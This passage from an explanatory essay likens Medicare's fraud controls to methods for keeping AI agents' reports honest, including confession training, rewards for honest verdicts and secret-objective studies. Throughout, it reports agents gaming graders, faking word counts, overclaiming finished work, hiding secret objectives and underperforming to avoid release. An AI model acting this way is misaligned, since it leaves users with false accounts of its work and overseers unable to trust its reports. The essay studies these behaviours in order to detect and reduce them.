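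When a customer replaces an AI agent, the company that sells it can lose money. A customer who refuses to pay for unverified work treats that company much as Medicare treats a hospital, so Medicare's methods apply with little change, though the company still has to find a way to change the model.

Training also differs from deterrence because it needs examples of the behavior it rewards. A hospital manager can read a new rule and do something the hospital has never done before. In experiments with code, Feng and colleagues found that rewarding a model for admitting failure could bring these admissions back while the model still produced some. Once the admissions had disappeared from its sampled answers, the reward had nothing to reinforce.

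Bottman and Oblomkov worked out how large the reward for honesty has to be when the grader can't detect a false verdict. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. It always earns *b* for answering "correct", even if the program has a bug. It earns *r* for answering "buggy" only if it also supplies an input on which the program fails. If it finds such an input with probability *p*, honesty about a buggy program pays better on average when

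*pr* > *b*

Training reinforces answers that score above the average for the same question, so honest verdicts should survive if *pr* is greater than *b*. For a model with *p* = 0.735, *r* must be more than 1.36 times *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings covering code, logic problems and school mathematics. Honesty counted as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict in 20 percent of cases or fewer, and no run in which *pr* was greater than *b* ended that way.

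Rewards far above the threshold did harm. When *pr* was three times *b*, two code models recognized only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct and called most of the rest buggy. A payer that rewarded hospitals too generously for reporting their own errors could similarly expect some reports of errors that never happened.

Honesty depended on more than the average reward. In one set of logic problems, *pr* was slightly below *b* at the start. Four models received *r* only for valid evidence, while four others received it at random, at a rate that gave the same average reward. Models in the first group became better at finding evidence, which raised *p*, and ended with honesty between 68 and 85 percent. Honesty collapsed in all four models in the second group. Since the two groups began with the same expected reward, this is good evidence that the check itself helped.

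The order of rewards mattered too. On harder logic problems, models trained first with a generous reward stayed at least 67 percent honest after the reward fell below the threshold. Models trained at the lower reward from the start dropped to between 4 and 15 percent, then recovered to at most 47 percent. Developers who want honest reports may therefore need to reward them well early in training, though these experiments used small models and short tasks.

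These results support a version of the fourth premise in which training replaces fear, but they also show a limit. In one set of runs where the model's honesty had fallen sharply, a probe of its internal numbers could still recover the true answer, so training had changed what the model reported without removing the information it needed to report honestly.

### Paying for a confession

Training a model against a detector can teach it to evade the detector without correcting the fault. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this problem by rewarding honesty separately from the work.

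After its main answer, the model writes a second output called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

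For a hospital, this would mean keeping the $2,800 from a false complication and receiving a bonus for disclosing it. Medicare could hardly afford to offer that. A developer can make the same offer to an AI agent because a training reward is only a number, but training then continues to reinforce the cheating.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehavior. The average probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 percent. This seems to be a share of all runs, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 40 percent of them, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11 percent of its misbehavior.

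Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might confess even when it could fool the judge. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating has the higher expected reward for the main answer. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated. If the judge accepts this account more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying.

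The argument depends on the judge being more likely to accept a true report than a false one. If an agent opened 25 of 40 files, a judge with the work record would accept a confession to this and reject a claim that the agent opened all 40. Without the record, the judge may find both statements equally plausible, in which case honesty has no advantage.

OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and it learned to put false word counts in brackets after them, which raised its answers' scores while their true accuracy fell. The work's strongest result is that the confessions became more honest during the same training, even though the same judge scored them, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. However, a wrong word count is easy to verify once someone points it out,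 unlike many faults in an agent's work.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the training mainly made it more likely to admit a failed objective and less likely to say it was unsure. The change is useful, but it could mean the model had become more thorough rather than more honest.

Results got worse on a test in which a high score would supposedly prevent the model's release. In most cases counted as failures to confess, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. A judge has to decide whether to accept such partial confessions. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the questions a developer asks and leave out problems the developer didn't think to ask about.

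A better test of honesty would give the model a reason to lie when questioned. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) ran one with GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 simple factual questions and trained the model to answer each one correctly once and wrongly once. After each answer, they trained it to say truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave the model tasks with an objective it was told to keep secret. In one, it had to book flights for visitors but secretly use only American Airlines, even though this cost far more.

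Before the training, the model never admitted to a secret objective when asked. Afterward, its answers showed whether it had one, with an F1 score of 0.98, and it falsely admitted to one in no more than 1 percent of cases. The training used only short questions and answers, so the effect carried over to a very different kind of task. But the model was reporting what it had been told to do, whether or not it had done it, so Li and colleagues did not test whether it would report its work truthfully.

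The training did not significantly change how often the model carried out its secret objectives. OpenAI likewise says that confessions reveal bad behavior without preventing it. The method is more like an informant's tip than a fine, because it helps a developer find faults but leaves the reason for them in place. If the developer used each confession to lower the reward for the main answer, the model could learn to stop confessing. Using confessions to fix the tasks and graders for a later model would avoid this, though neither study tested that approach.

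Developers can also try to preserve a model's existing honesty. During training, Feng and colleagues penalized models for drifting from their starting behavior on failed answers. In a larger model, false claims of success fell from 27 to 14 percent of failed answers, and failures it didn't mention fell from 21 to 2 percent. The penalty did not directly reward admitting failure. The smaller models lost some accuracy on the task, while the larger one improved slightly.

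### Better work or better paperwork

Hospitals facing more audits bought software that checks a patient's record against the payer's rules. A doctor using it may reconsider an unnecessary admission, or may add the sentence an auditor will look for and admit the patient anyway.

An agent that checks its work before reporting can also respond in different ways. If it finds that it opened only 25 of 40 files, it can read the other 15, admit that it did not read them, or remove the file count from its report. Only reading the files improves the work. Admitting the gap still helps the user, who learns that the review is incomplete, but removing the count helps only the agent.

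The starting point in this example is the rounded OverclaimBench result. The other rows are invented outcomes for a self-check that reduces false claims of a full review from 36 to 10 in every 100 runs.

| Result of the self-check | Complete review | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-check | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |
| The agent does more work | 58 | 13 | 19 | 10 |
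| The agent admits more gaps | 32 | 39 | 19 | 10 |
| The agent leaves more out | 32 | 13 | 45 | 10 |

A developer who counted only false claims would see the same improvement in all three cases. To tell them apart, the developer should turn the self-check on for a random half of the runs and measure the work and the report independently. The share of planted defects that the agent finds is a better measure of the work than the number of files it opens, provided that the self-check doesn't reveal where the defects are. The best evidence about the report is whether the agent discloses more of what counts against it.

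Smyth and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they required agents to use subagents. The work clearly improved, with the share of lines that agents read rising from 67.0 to 87.3 percent and the share of planted defects they reported rising from 49.9 to 69.6 percent. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, a larger share of the reports were misleading. A developer would have needed to track both defects and misleading reports to see both changes.

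A self-check can also turn into self-praise. Yang and colleagues cite an assistant, trained with a method called SALMON, that added statements to its answers calling them helpful or perfect. Its developers had to add a rule telling it not to judge its own performance.

### Which methods carry over

Even if all four premises were true of AI agents, the conclusion would not follow for every method. Comparing a hospital with its peers works because hospitals don't all have the same habits, but copies of one model may have the same ones. Each method has its own conditions, and researchers have tested some on agents but not others.

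| Payer method | Counterpart for AI agents | Condition it needs | Tested on agents or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-change study | Change what the grader rewards, or what the model believes it rewards, and compare reports | Nothing else changes, and there are enough training runs to rule out chance | Partly tested: Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs, and Bottman and Oblomkov changed rewards on short tasks |
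| Audit of medical charts | Compare the final report with the work record | The agent can't alter the record | Tested by Smyth and colleagues and Yang and colleagues |
| Extrapolation from a sample | Estimate the rate of false reports from randomly chosen runs | The sample represents the work in question | Tested by Yang and colleagues on 435 reports |
| Comparison with peers | Give different models the same tasks | The models don't all share the fault | Tested for cheating rates, but not as a way to find faults that models share |
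| Adjustment for how sick patients are | Assign the tasks, or weight them by difficulty | The agent doesn't supply the difficulty rating | Inferred as a remedy for agents that choose easy tasks |
| Test for fuller records | Check whether reports also include more failures | Admitting a failure costs the agent something | Inferred |
| Rate cut for every hospital | Mark down all favorable reports | Agents exaggerate by similar amounts | Inferred, and unfair to accurate agents |
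| Random audits | Check some claims regardless of what the agent reports | The result affects later training or use | Partly tested: Zhang and colleagues tested fully independent checks on models, but only calculated the effect of a 10 percent floor |
| Fines | Give false reports a lower training reward than honest ones | The grader detects them, or pays enough for honest verdicts that the model can prove | Partly tested: Bottman and Oblomkov raised the pay for honest verdicts in small models |
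| Rewards for informants | Reward the model for confessing its own faults | The judge can verify a confession, and confessing doesn't lower the main reward | Tested by OpenAI, mostly on faults other than overclaiming |
| Compliance software | Have the agent check its work before reporting | The developer measures the work separately from the report | Inferred, though warnings sent to agents during a task have reduced false reports |
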